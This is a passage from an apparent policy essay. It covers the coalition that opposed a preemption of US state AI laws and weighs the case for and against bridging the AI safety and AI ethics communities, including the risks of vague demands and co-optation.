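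Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Two weeks later, more than 130 organisations wrote to Congress: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026)). A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, which a ceiling would forbid.

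By late November, Congress was considering a federal minimum standard for AI that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three leading proposals in Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

It is hard to say how much of this the coalition caused. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend state powers, and the 99–1 vote suggests that the ban had lost nearly all its support by then. Defeating the ban also created no new protections, and federal pressure on the states continued by other means. In Utah, for example, a frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His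 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Even so, this is the best evidence that any of the proposals has worked in politics. People with different fears agreed on one concrete demand, kept to it for a year and a half, and mostly got it. The proposals for a common risk method and for opposing concentrated power have no comparable result. Häggström could claim the coalition as a partial success because it opposed people who wanted fewer rules. However, its members agreed on a policy and didn't have to agree on who the enemy was.

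### The case against bridging

Cooperation can hide disagreements that will matter later. The coalition never had to decide what a federal floor should contain. Some safety groups may want the government to license the most capable models, while some ethics groups may think licences would favour the large companies that can afford them. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle because nobody knows in advance which question will end them. They also warn that a quick compromise can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

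Demands can also become vaguer as more people join. Everyone can support "responsible AI development", which wouldn't require any company to change anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, since people give up their argument about principles and get no policy in return. They propose agreeing only on specific measures, such as a certificate that requires named tests. The coalition met that standard easily because blocking a ban is a very specific demand. Designing a joint audit would be much harder.

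Companies and researchers can borrow the other community's language without adopting its commitments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this co-optation. A developer might present a filter for racist insults as proof that its model is "safe", although the filter doesn't show whether the model has hidden goals. Another might mention fairness in its safety framework but set no threshold at which discrimination would delay a release. Each could answer critics by pointing to its partners in the other community.

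AI safety and AI ethics may also benefit from staying separate. Separate communities make different mistakes, and a critic who depends on the goodwill of a joint project may go easier on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that open confrontation can be useful, for example by exposing whose evidence counts and who decides which research gets funded. Torres would presumably go further, since someone who believes that safety researchers will eventually join the AI race has no reason to lend them credibility.

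These objections are strongest against merging the communities or writing joint statements of principle. They are much weaker against an experiment like the one with four versions of a model, because the two teams could reject each other's politics and still agree on how many dangerous requests got through. Political coalitions can partly address the objections by publishing their disagreements along with their demand, as the May 2025 signers did when they acknowledged that they would differ over the rest of the bill.
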